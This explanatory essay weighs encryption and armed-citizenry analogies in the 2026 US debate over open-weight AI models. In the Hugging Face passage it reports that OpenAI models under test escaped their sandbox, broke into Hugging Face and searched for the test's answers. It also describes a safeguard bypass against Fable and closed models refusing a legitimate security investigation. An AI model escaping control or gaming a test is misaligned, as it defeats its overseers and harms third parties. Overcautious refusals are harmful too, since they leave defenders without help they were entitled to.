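# Encryption and armed-citizenry comparisons in the case for open AI model weights

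## Open weights, encryption and the two arguments from history

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Many people who want weights to stay freely downloadable cite the history of encryption. They point out that governments tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but it spread anyway and went on to protect people from surveillance. Some also cite an older and more contested precedent, that weapons in the hands of the public deter tyrants. Critics think weights are too different from ciphers and guns for either precedent to prove much.

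### What a download contains

A language model turns text into numbers and runs them through many multiplications and additions to score every word or piece of a word that could come next. The weights are, roughly, the multipliers. They start out random. During training, a program has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures how far off the prediction was, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved it. After trillions of pieces, the result is a file of numbers. Beam, a model that the US start-up Reflection AI released in October 2026, has 501 billion weights, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. At two bytes each, they take up about a terabyte, far more than a laptop can hold in memory. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that other open-weight models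 are small enough for a personal device.

A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or authorises. Customers send requests over the internet, and the developer can log or screen them, change the model or close an account. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes a spectrum from closed models to fully open-source ones, whose developers release the weights, the code and information about the training data. Many open-weight releases fall between the two, giving users the weights but not all of the code and data information.

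The weights are enough to run the model in private. If the user owns the machine, her questions never leave it, so no company holds a log that it could read, sell or hand to the police. But someone who wants to run a model of Beam's size will usually rent servers, and then a cloud company is involved.

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can also change its behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, often on no more than a few thousand new examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model to teach it the shorthand in its notes. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. If the new examples show full answers to requests that the developer trained the model to turn down, the model becomes more likely to answer them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing advanced open-weight models, lists this among the risks that current rules do not handle. Some closed developers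 sell fine-tuning too, but they run it on their own servers, where they can inspect the examples and reject the job.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can keep them. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic, a leading closed-model developer, that led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models, according to Axios's *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Access was later restored, but Fortune (2026) reported Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's warning that customers abroad would hedge with Chinese or other foreign systems if US models could disappear at such short notice. A letter could not have removed weights already stored on customers' own disks. This permanence also has a drawback. *Beyond the Binary* stresses that nobody can recall weights after release, whereas a developer who discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can correct it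 for every user at once.

### The letter of 24 July 2026

The dispute over open weights intensified in the United States in the summer of 2026. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed close to the best American models on several measures. In a joint British and American government evaluation, however, its hacking ability was well below that of other leading models. Most of the capable open-weight models were already Chinese, and American firms were adopting them because they were cheap.

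Within days, officials in Washington were again discussing restrictions that they had dropped the year before. Axios, in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), described four of them:

- placing Chinese AI companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would in effect cut off US access to their models without a licence
- an executive order allowing US companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
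- rules against Chinese open models under the department's powers over supply chains
- a government advisory on the threat from Chinese labs, which would have discouraged companies from using their models.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had killed all four in 2025. The New York Times reported, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, that the revived discussion also included a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly threatened sanctions, citing distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The administration accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. The technology writer Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, thought the charge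 exaggerated because Fable had been public for so short a time.

Twenty-five companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, answered on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*. Masnick credits Nvidia with organising the letter, while the programmer Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft.

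OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three leading developers of closed models, were not among the first signers. OpenAI and Google signed within days. Willison counted 235 signers by 2 August, and a later version of the list has about 270, including Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban. The blog post *Responsibility follows control* summarises his statement as backing mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

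The signers argued that open weights widen access to AI, keep a few firms from controlling it, free customers from dependence on one supplier and let many outsiders find and repair security flaws. They conceded that a developer loses control of weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They replied that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that if there were only a handful of closed models, each would be a single point of failure.

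Companies on every side of the dispute had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and the delivery company DoorDash, which signed the letter, plans to move routine analytics to Chinese open-weight models because of their price, according to Fortune. Closed developers would have fewer cheap competitors if open models were restricted. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official whom the Times interviewed, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry". These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they may help explain why the letter focuses on customers and competition and doesn't mention surveillance, encryption or tyranny.

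The letter is also broader than the threat that prompted it. The signers asked Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models in general. But every measure in the press reports concerned Chinese models, and none would have stopped an American company from publishing weights. Axios noted in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) that the administration was defending open development in the same week that it accused Moonshot.

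### What Washington has decided since

The broad restrictions were not imposed. In early August the White House finalized a framework that lets developers voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. The framework leaves out open models, and its text, which the White House chose not to publish, says that nothing in it restricts them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That exemption may not last, since officials told companies the same week that they were considering extending the framework to open weights, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*.

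According to Zhou, by mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation or banned their models from the commercial market. The limits Congress has enacted or proposed apply to the government's own use. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 already bars the Defense Department from acquiring or using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from several countries, with case-by-case waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. A House bill pending in October, H.R. 10670, would keep Chinese models, and software built on them, out of federal agencies. A section of the Senate's next defence bill, also pending, would extend the Pentagon's ban to more developers and to "derivative" models, meaning models fine-tuned or distilled from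 a banned one. Zhou's newsletter is unreliable on details, since it calls Donald Trump a former president, but its account is consistent with the act already in force.

The firmest step since the letter was a 132-page rule on hardware, which the Commerce Department issued on 16 November. It restricts sales of advanced AI chips to outside data centres in countries under US arms embargoes, including China, and requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Its stated purpose, quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), is to hinder companies based in "countries of concern" from training advanced models on US chips. The rule restricts compute, the processing capacity needed to train or run a model, but does not restrict the copying of finished weights.

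### How encryption removes the company in the middle

The signers cited the open-source software movement of the 1980s as their precedent. The arguments from encryption and from arms are more ambitious because they concern what citizens can do when a government turns against them.

In older ciphers, the same key encrypts and decrypts a message, so two people have to share a secret key before they can write to each other safely. In the 1970s, researchers removed that need by developing public-key encryption, in which a published key encrypts the message and only the matching private key can decrypt it. RSA is one such scheme.

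Ben picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and keeps them secret. He publishes their product, 33, and a second number, 3, as his public key. His private key is 7, which he can work out because he knows the primes. He first calculates (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, then finds the number below 20 which, when multiplied by the published 3, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 20.

Ana wants to send Ben the number 4. She raises it to the power of 3, which gives 64, divides that by 33 and sends him the remainder, 31. Ben raises 31 to the power of 7, divides the result by 33 and gets a remainder of 4.

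An eavesdropper sees 33, 3 and 31. To find the 7, she would have to split 33 into its primes, which is quick. But the product in a standard modern key has more than six hundred digits, and nobody has publicly split one that large. Programs mostly use public-key methods to agree on a temporary shared key, then use that key to encrypt the conversation.

End-to-end encryption applies this to a messaging service. Many services encrypt a message only on its way to the company's server, where the company can decrypt and read it before sending it on. With end-to-end encryption, the private keys stay on the two phones, so the company carries the 31 but cannot recover the 4. If a court orders it to hand over the conversation, it can supply the scrambled text and perhaps a record of who wrote to whom and when, which the encryption does not hide.

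A chokepoint is a company, server or supplier through which a government can control everyone's use of a technology. When users hold their own encryption keys, the messaging company is no longer a chokepoint for the content of their messages. Open weights are similar in that when people run a model on their own machines, there is no company in the middle for officials to pressure.

### The two arguments and how to test them

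The argument from encryption, in outline:

1. In the 1990s governments tried to restrict strong encryption, warning that criminals and terrorists would use it, and they failed because programs such as PGP, a free tool for encrypting email, were information that anyone could copy.
2. Once ordinary people had strong encryption it protected them from surveillance, and the benefit outweighed the harm that officials had predicted.
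3. Model weights are also information that anyone can copy, and officials give similar warnings about them.

Therefore attempts to restrict open weights will probably fail, and governments should not make them.

In that conclusion, "will probably fail" rests on the first premise and "should not" rests mostly on the second, so a person can accept one part without the other. Many people might, for example, think the spread of weights is unstoppable and still regret it.

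The armed-citizenry argument runs as follows, with tyranny meaning rule by force or surveillance that citizens cannot contest or remove by lawful means:

1. Where the public holds weapons widely, a would-be tyrant faces resistance that deters or defeats him.
2. Capable AI is becoming power of a comparable kind, and a state or company that alone possessed it could watch, persuade and coerce people who had nothing to answer it with.

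Therefore citizens should hold capable models that no authority can switch off.

An advocate who compares open weights to an armed citizenry need not claim that the weights are harmless. People who make this argument about guns accept that an armed public will lead to some deaths.

Both arguments reason from a past case to a present one, so each depends on whether the precedent happened as told, what caused the result, and whether that cause is present for weights. A precedent that did not happen as told supports nothing. If the good result came from something other than the technology's spread, such as a court ruling or a change in the market, the spread deserves less of the credit. People who argue by analogy tend to skip the last question. If the cause is absent for weights, the case for leaving them open has to rest on something other than history, but it does not follow that they should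 be restricted.

The signers' account of their precedent, open-source software, is broadly true, since it did come to support most of the internet. It did so partly because anyone could copy the code and build on it without asking permission, which is also true of open weights, at least where the licence allows it. The signers also credit openness with better security, which came from programmers reading the code, finding the faulty line and fixing it. Nobody can read 501 billion numbers that way. Researchers can probe how an open model behaves and retrain it, which is useful, but it is a weaker kind of inspection than reading code. The precedent therefore supports what the signers wrote about access and competition more than what they wrote about security.

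## The case from encryption

People who cite encryption in defence of open weights make four different claims, often together. They say that a lawful technology should be allowed to exist without a central point of control, that restrictions hinder defenders but not attackers, that control is futile because nobody can recall published mathematics, and that dissidents need AI tools whose queries no company can read or hand over. Some of these claims could be true even if others were false. The futility claim depends on the history of encryption being accurate, while the claim about dissidents would hold even if no government had ever tried to restrict a cipher.

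The strongest proponents of these claims are advocacy groups. Coin Center campaigns in Washington for cryptocurrency, and the Human Rights Foundation equips opponents of authoritarian governments with AI tools. Their examples, including two events from the summer of 2026, need checking.

### Technology without a chokepoint

Coin Center published its version of the argument, *America Should Out-Open China*, the day before the industry letter. In it, Van Valkenburgh, Agrawal and Pieper (2026) treat open AI, strong encryption and cryptocurrency as parts of one dispute over "whether lawful technology may exist without a government-accessible chokepoint". Their reasoning comes from a debate about cryptocurrency law. The CLARITY Act shields developers who write payment software but cannot seize users' money or stop their transactions. A former National Security Council official criticised the act,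 arguing that accountability follows power. Van Valkenburgh and colleagues accept that principle but think it supports their side. They argue that a developer with no power over users has little to answer for, and that a government that insists on an accountable middleman is asking someone to restore that power so that officials can use it. On this reasoning, no law should require an AI developer to keep the ability to watch its users or cut them off.

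People who make this argument openly acknowledge that criminals will gain as well as dissidents. They answer with a wager they attribute to the American constitution, that because people are fallible, concentrated power is more dangerous than a few criminal syndicates. In their view, the state should punish bad conduct instead of controlling everyone's tools in advance.

This argument doesn't depend on what happened in the 1990s, but it does depend on how much harm criminals can do. The comparison with encryption may make the risk look smaller than it is, because encryption gives criminals secrecy, while a capable model may also carry out part of the crime. Van Valkenburgh and colleagues don't estimate how much more harm that could cause.

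They also cite the export controls behind the June takedown of Anthropic's models as a warning to anyone who depends on a closed model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

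Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, although the order did not tell it to cut off Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved Mythos for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable returned on 1 July. The controls therefore lasted 18 days and the public outage about 19, although press accounts vary between two weeks and three. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

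The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. The company still trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and it promised the government early access to future models.

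The episode is good evidence that the chokepoint exists and that officials will use it. After a single letter, which by Anthropic's account gave no details of the security concern, people the order did not cover lost access to a product. The episode is weaker evidence that chokepoints are bad. The government had a plausible worry about hacking and lifted the order within three weeks. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but said the state should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Someone who wants the government to be able to block dangerous models can accept these facts and conclude that the power needs better rules.

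The Defense Department had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Opponents of chokepoints can fairly cite this as another case of official pressure, but Anthropic could refuse only because it controlled access to its models. A developer that has published its weights has no practical way to withhold them from the Pentagon or any other government.

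### Rules that bind only defenders

Key escrow means keeping copies of decryption keys so that the state can obtain them. Van Valkenburgh and colleagues cite the Clipper chip, the US government's attempt to offer encryption on those terms. They argue that criminals and hostile states would never have chosen it, since strong encryption without escrow already existed, and that only law-abiding users would have had the weaker encryption. They say safeguards on closed AI models have the same fault, because an attacker can pick a model that lacks them.

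Their example is an intrusion at Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and keys, and spread through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff tried to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events, which was full of real attack commands and malicious code. They first submitted this material to leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it did not send the stolen credentials in the log outside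 the company, as using a hosted model would have.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in an interview that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Any veteran of the encryption disputes would recognise the language. Delangue has an interest in saying this because his business is built on open models. But SANS, a company that trains security staff, gives similar advice in a course on attacking and testing AI systems. It recommends testing a capable open-weight model before an emergency, because a process for requesting exceptions from a closed provider is no substitute.

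The intruder's identity complicates the example. When Hugging Face first described the attack, it did not know which model was responsible, and Delangue assumed that humans had started it. The attack came from OpenAI's own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. Forlini (2026) explains in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI had been running them in a restricted environment on a hacking test called ExploitGym. They escaped through an unknown flaw in another company's software and searched Hugging Face's datasets for the test's answers. So this was not a case of criminals ignoring the rules by downloading an unrestricted model, but the defenders would have faced the same difficulty if a criminal gang had attacked them.

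Forlini also reports that the closed models Hugging Face tried were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which connects the two events. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and the new filter it added to satisfy the government flagged still more of them during ordinary coding. Fable came back on 1 July, and the attack began on 9 July. Nobody has shown that the new filter stopped Hugging Face, and the refusals from Opus suggest that it was not the only obstacle. Still, officials had just pressed a company to tighten a safeguard of the kind that then hindered a defender, which is close to what Coin Center means by "friendly fire".

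It is less clear that open weights are the remedy. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, used the same incident to argue for removing limits on American models, which would have solved the refusal problem without publishing any weights. Another option is Anthropic's arrangement for Mythos, which gives vetted defenders a closed model with fewer safeguards. That works only for organisations approved before they are attacked, and it does not help a company that cannot let its credentials leave its own servers. Hugging Face, more careful than some of its admirers, advised defenders to have a model ready that they could run themselves, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

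The defender claim depends on attackers having a good alternative to the restricted tool, not on the history of the Clipper chip. In the 1990s the alternative was encryption without escrow. For AI, the obvious one is an open-weight model with its refusals trained away, although attackers can also trick a closed model into helping. If a government could keep capable weights out of circulation, attackers would also lose much of that alternative, and the complaint about one-sided rules would be much weaker. The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that no government can do this.

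### Whether control is futile

Alec Muffett, a security engineer and long-standing defender of end-to-end encryption, thinks history shows that trying to secure model weights is pointless. Muffett (2025), in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, was answering a report that advised AI developers on protecting their weights from theft. He compares this effort with earlier attempts to control the Unix operating system's source code, cryptography, and copied music and films, but he argues only the Unix comparison and just lists the other two.

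AT&T owned Unix and let universities see its source code under strict legal terms. Researchers needed the code, so they largely ignored the terms and passed copies around. This went on from about 1975 to about 1995, by which time Linux, an open-source replacement, was good enough to use on many kinds of machine. Most commercial versions of Unix then died out or survived in niches. Muffett expects the same for AI. He notes that in less than two years the field had gone from the first leak of a major company's model to hobbyists running models with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers. He advises giving the technology away and staying ahead by innovating.

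AT&T could not stop people from copying its Unix code, but its product survived twenty years of copying. Linux, which programmers wrote from scratch, destroyed that product. The equivalent in AI is a rival who trains a comparable model and publishes it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. This partly supports Muffett, because a company gains little from guarding its weights perfectly if a similar model is free to download six months later. But volunteers could write Linux on their own computers, while training a leading model takes far more money and hardware.

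Ciphers are less like model weights than they first appear. A competent programmer who has read a description of the RSA method can write a working program even if every existing copy has been destroyed, but no description of Beam would let a reader recover its 501 billion weights. Weights last only as long as somebody keeps a copy. In this respect they resemble music files more than mathematics, and Muffett leaves the music comparison undeveloped.

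The futility claim is stronger for weights that are already public. Once thousands of people have downloaded them, it is almost certainly true, and supporters of regulation agree, including in *Beyond the Binary*. Muffett concludes that control is a waste of effort, while supporters of regulation conclude that the decision to publish deserves great care.

The claim is much more doubtful for weights that a developer still holds. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage grants that protecting anything from a determined state is extremely hard, since the attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once. But he thinks the effort is sometimes worthwhile, and that weights in particular are a good thing to protect. A terabyte file is also harder to smuggle out than a page of algebra. Muffett's three precedents don't settle this question, because in each case many people already had the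 material.

In a milder version of the argument, states can manage without control, whether or not it is possible. Third Way's *Open-Source AI is a National Security Imperative* (2025) holds that the United States did better by adapting to strong encryption than by fighting it. When investigators urgently need to get into locked phones, they buy tools from hacking companies, and Apple remains free to make its phones as secure as it can. Third Way also argues that published ciphers are the most trustworthy because experts have tried for years to break them and failed. It suggests that the best-known AI models may prove safest for the same reason, but concedes that a model's weights, unlike the code of an encryption program, are nearly inscrutable.

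This argument depends more on history than the other arguments from encryption do. If encryption did more damage than Third Way believes, or if adapting to it was harder, the argument loses most of its force. It also predates some relevant evidence. Third Way and Muffett both published on 30 January 2025, when Third Way could count on one hand the reported abuses of Meta's Llama, then the leading American open-weight model. Eighteen months later, models under test were breaking into other companies' systems without being told to.

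### Questions that no company can read

*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, by Alex Gladstein (2026), chief strategy officer of the Human Rights Foundation, begins with the example of a dissident planning a protest for the next day. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, the company that runs it can read her questions. A government could demand her records from the company, or a spy or a rogue employee could steal them. Running an open-weight model on her own machine removes those risks. Gladstein adds that closed models generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which shuts out many people under authoritarian rule.

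The claim follows from how the two kinds of model work, so it doesn't depend on precedent. Anthropic says it requires customer data for Fable to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, which supports the part of the claim about records. Even a user who trusts Anthropic completely may prefer that the data not exist.

Gladstein's evidence that activists benefit is less specific. He says the foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of prominent campaigners, including Venezuela's Leopoldo López and Afghanistan's Roya Mahboob. People he has worked with have built online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, tools for organising protests more securely, and ways to communicate when a government shuts down the internet. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF’s AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #5* (2025) describes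 a similar project in detail. Farida Nabourema, a Togolese activist, used AI to build a virtual museum about Sylvanus Olympio, the country's only democratically elected president, whom soldiers killed in a 1963 coup.

These projects show that AI can save activists a lot of work, but not that the activists needed open weights. A museum is meant for the public, so a closed model could have helped to build it. The assistants don't show a need for open weights either. Gladstein (2026) explains in an earlier article, *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, that OpenClaw, the program that drew the foundation into this work, can run on Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini as well as on an open model such as DeepSeek. Protest tools are a better example, because the questions themselves could put someone in prison, but Gladstein doesn't say which models produced the tools.

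The main practical obstacle, which he acknowledges, is that running a model on one's own device is still at an early stage. He calls this the "holy grail", but models small enough for a phone are too weak to power the assistants that activists need. Progress is faster on computers than on phones. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #13* reports that Meta has released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model designed to run private assistants on a Mac or PC, and another issue recommends Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B for high-end machines.

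For people without such a machine, the foundation suggests two compromises. A proxy service mixes a user's questions with those of other customers before passing them to a closed model. This hides who asked a question but not what they asked. A secure enclave is sealed hardware on someone else's server that processes encrypted questions so that the company providing the model cannot read them, though the user has to trust that the enclave works as promised. When the foundation described enclave services in December 2025, they ran only open models. Gladstein can therefore also argue that open weights can protect people who will never own the hardware to run them.

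Privacy also depends on where the model runs, whatever its licence. The foundation praises GLM 5.2 because people can use it privately on their own equipment, but warns that Z.ai's hosted version sends users' data to servers in China, where the Communist Party can compel the company to hand it over. It adds that the model's answers may contain the party's censorship and propaganda even when people use it privately.

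Users of encryption did not have to accept a weaker tool to get privacy. In the 1990s, a dissident with a cheap computer and a copy of PGP had protection about as strong as money could buy. A dissident today can keep her questions private by using a small model on her own laptop, but she will get worse answers than a government that can afford to run the largest models.

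## The case from an armed citizenry

Encryption can hide a dissident's plans from the police, but it gives her no power over the police, and the armed-citizenry argument is about power. The American version of the argument dates from the debate over ratifying the Constitution, and the original was more careful than the slogans later drawn from it.

### Madison's arithmetic

In January 1788, New York had not yet decided whether to ratify the Constitution, and opponents warned that the new federal government would absorb the states. James Madison (1788) replied in *The Federalist 46*, one of a series of newspaper essays supporting ratification, that the states would win any contest with the federal government, mostly for reasons unrelated to weapons. People would feel more attached to their state's government. If Congress overreached, citizens could refuse to cooperate with federal officers,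 and state legislatures could put legal obstacles in their way. He thought the federal government would hardly be willing to continue if several neighbouring states did this together.

Madison discusses armies only after granting his opponents a supposition he calls extravagant, that the people and the states would elect a long succession of traitors and then watch quietly while the traitors built an army to use against them. Even then, he says, the army would probably lose. By the best estimates he had, no country could keep more than a hundredth of its population, or a twenty-fifth of those able to bear arms, in a standing army. For the United States, that meant at most 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers. A militia of nearly half a million armed citizens would oppose them, or roughly 17 to 20 for every soldier. He cites the recent defeat of the British as evidence.

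The same limit applied in Europe, yet kings kept their thrones. Madison attributes this partly to European governments' fear of trusting their people with arms. But Europeans also lacked elected local governments that could direct a national revolt, and militia officers appointed by those governments. He is more confident about the combination than about arms alone. He says it is "not certain" that Europeans would fail to free themselves with only arms, but affirms "with the greatest assurance" that every tyranny in Europe would soon fall if they also had such governments and officers.

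So the half million is the strength of an organised force under elected governments, not a count of gun owners. Anyone who borrows the argument for AI has to say what would replace the states and the officers. A million people with the same model on their laptops have equipment, but no chain of command and no elected body to decide when the government has become a tyranny.

Madison's ratio protects the public because a ruler needs soldiers, who cost money and come from the population they would have to suppress. If AI let a government use machines for much of the work of soldiers, informers and censors, a limit of one soldier per hundred people would no longer restrain it. This is probably the best reason to think the old argument is relevant to AI, but it doesn't settle whether putting software on citizens' computers would restore that restraint.

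### Arms and dependence

Madison drew on a much older republican tradition, which Shalhope (1986), in *The Armed Citizen in the Early Republic*, traces back to Machiavelli. Machiavelli believed that a republic depended on citizens who could earn their own living and were willing to fight. He thought that allowing arms to some citizens and denying them to others was dangerous and violated freedom. The French theorist Jean Bodin agreed about the effect of an armed public, but he favoured absolute monarchy and so opposed arming commoners, who he warned would want a part in the government.

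Sir Walter Raleigh listed disarmament among the methods of a tyrant, who would collect the people's weapons "under pretense of keeping them safe" and later hand them out to men he trusted. People who suspect that AI companies invoke safety to keep the best models for themselves make much the same accusation.

The English writer James Harrington added land ownership to the theory in the seventeenth century. A farmer who owned his fields had no landlord or employer who could starve him into obedience. If he also owned weapons, he didn't have to rely on anyone else's soldiers. In the following century, James Burgh thought that arms distinguished a free man from a slave, because a slave has to depend on his owner for defence.

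These writers feared what philosophers now call domination. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) summarises the best-known modern account, Philip Pettit's, as the view that freedom is the absence of domination rather than the absence of interference. A kindly master may never interfere with his slave, but the slave is still unfree because the master could change his mind. By this standard, someone who depends on a closed model has a complaint even if the company that runs it has always treated her well.

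Simpson thinks the ideal contradicts itself. To be free of domination by the government, the people must have the power to resist it. But if they have that much power, they can also dominate any individual, so armed neighbours can be a threat as well as the government.

The older republicans partly avoided this problem because, as Shalhope notes, they wanted arms only for virtuous citizens with a stake in public peace. New Hampshire's ratifying convention asked that Congress never disarm any citizen except those who had been in actual rebellion. A developer who publishes weights can't choose who gets them, so an advocate who relies on the republican tradition is defending much broader access than the republicans proposed.

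### Levinson's reluctant defence

The Second Amendment, which came three years after Madison's essay, describes a well-regulated militia as necessary to the security of a free state and protects the right of the people to keep and bear arms. Legal scholars gave it little attention for much of the twentieth century. Sanford Levinson, a law professor at the University of Texas, belonged to the American Civil Liberties Union and supported gun regulation. In *The Embarrassing Second Amendment*, Levinson (1989) suspected that people like him neglected the amendment because they feared the other side's reading might be right.

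Levinson found strong evidence that "militia" in the eighteenth century meant the whole body of citizens, not a force like today's National Guard. On that reading, the armed public is a third part of the constitutional structure, ready to resist either the federal government or the states. He compares it to the press, since journalists check a government by exposing what it does and an armed population may be the check of last resort. The Supreme Court recognised an individual right to arms in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), but centred that right on self-defence.

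Early defenders of an armed public gave little weight to the harm it might do. The American writer Joel Barlow, whom Shalhope quotes, saw "no possible disadvantage" in it so long as the people controlled their own government. Levinson, writing in 1989, acknowledges the harm. He cites a speech by the retired justice Lewis Powell, who noted that the United States had more than 40,000 murders in 1986 and 1987, and that 60% of them involved firearms. Levinson admits that it looks "almost crazy" to protect something that does such harm and has so little apparent benefit.

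He replies that other rights have harmful effects too. The rules that protect criminal defendants let some guilty people go free, and free speech obliges people to put up with vicious racists. Civil libertarians don't abandon those rights because of these harms, so he asks why they should weigh harms only when the subject is guns. It is a good question for someone who already accepts that the right exists. Part of the argument over model weights is whether there is such a right, so the harms can't be set aside at the start.

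### Deterrence, resistance and independence

These writers describe three ways in which arms might protect freedom, often without separating them. The first is deterrence. John Trenchard and Walter Moyle, who wrote against standing armies, thought that people able to defend themselves would rarely have to, so that their swords might "grow rusty" (quoted by Shalhope). Levinson, writing a few months after the Chinese army killed demonstrators around Tiananmen Square, repeats the claim of some gun-rights supporters that China's rulers would hardly have dared to do so if all citizens had kept arms. He makes a weaker claim himself, that a state can suppress protest more easily when the population is disarmed than when it must expect injuries and deaths among its own soldiers and officials. He points to Northern Ireland and the territories occupied by Israel, where Britain and Israel had not gained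 control despite having much better weapons.

To deter repression, armed citizens must be able to make it damaging for the rulers, and the rulers must know this, but the citizens don't need to be able to win. Deterrence is very hard to observe because, when it works, the repression doesn't occur.

Resistance means fighting a tyrant and beating him. Joseph Story, an early Supreme Court justice whom Levinson quotes, distinguished it from deterrence. He wrote that the right to arms is a "strong moral check" on rulers, and that if they seize power anyway, it will generally let the people "resist and triumph over them". Madison's argument about half a million armed citizens also relies on resistance. The Heritage Foundation's *How Does an Armed People Secure a Free State?* makes a modern version of the case, treating an armed public as a failsafe in case a government ignores the separation of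 powers and the rights people have on paper. Resistance requires far more of citizens than deterrence does, since they need numbers, leaders and some agreement about when to start.

Being armed makes people more independent even when there is no tyrant to resist, because the state has less to withhold from people who can protect themselves. Harrington's farmer is independent in this sense even if he never fires a shot. Levinson thinks republican principles imply that citizens should take part in enforcing the law and defending liberty instead of leaving both to professional soldiers and police. The gun-rights group Open Source Defense makes a similar point in *OSD 117*, which says that gun ownership decentralises decisions about who may defend themselves and how.

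Of the three, independence applies to AI most easily. A model on a person's own machine keeps working whatever a company or an official decides, and she can benefit from that without threatening anyone. Deterrence and resistance are harder to apply. An officer might hesitate to send soldiers against people who own rifles because rifles can wound soldiers. A model can write, translate, plan and find flaws in software, but only the last of these looks much like a weapon.

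An advocate who wants to make the whole argument must therefore say either that citizens would use their models to attack the government's computers, or that knowledge, persuasion and organisation are the kinds of force that matter against a modern tyranny. Few people would want to make the first claim in an open letter. The second is more attractive and quite possibly true, but it would make the printing press a closer precedent than firearms.

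A broader version of the argument depends less on fighting. *Tyranny Prevention* (Petitt, 2020), a law student's case for protecting military-style weapons, takes its definition of tyranny from another of Madison's essays, as the accumulation of all powers in the same hands. Preventing tyranny can then include stopping that accumulation before anyone has abused those powers. Most people who apply the argument to AI have something like this in mind. They worry that a few companies or a government will end up with all the capable models, and they say little about what citizens would do to a tyrant already in power.

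### A Second Amendment for AI

By December 2024 the comparison was familiar enough to appear in a headline. In *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), the libertarian magazine Reason asked a founder of the "effective accelerationism" movement, which wants AI to develop as fast as possible, whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI".

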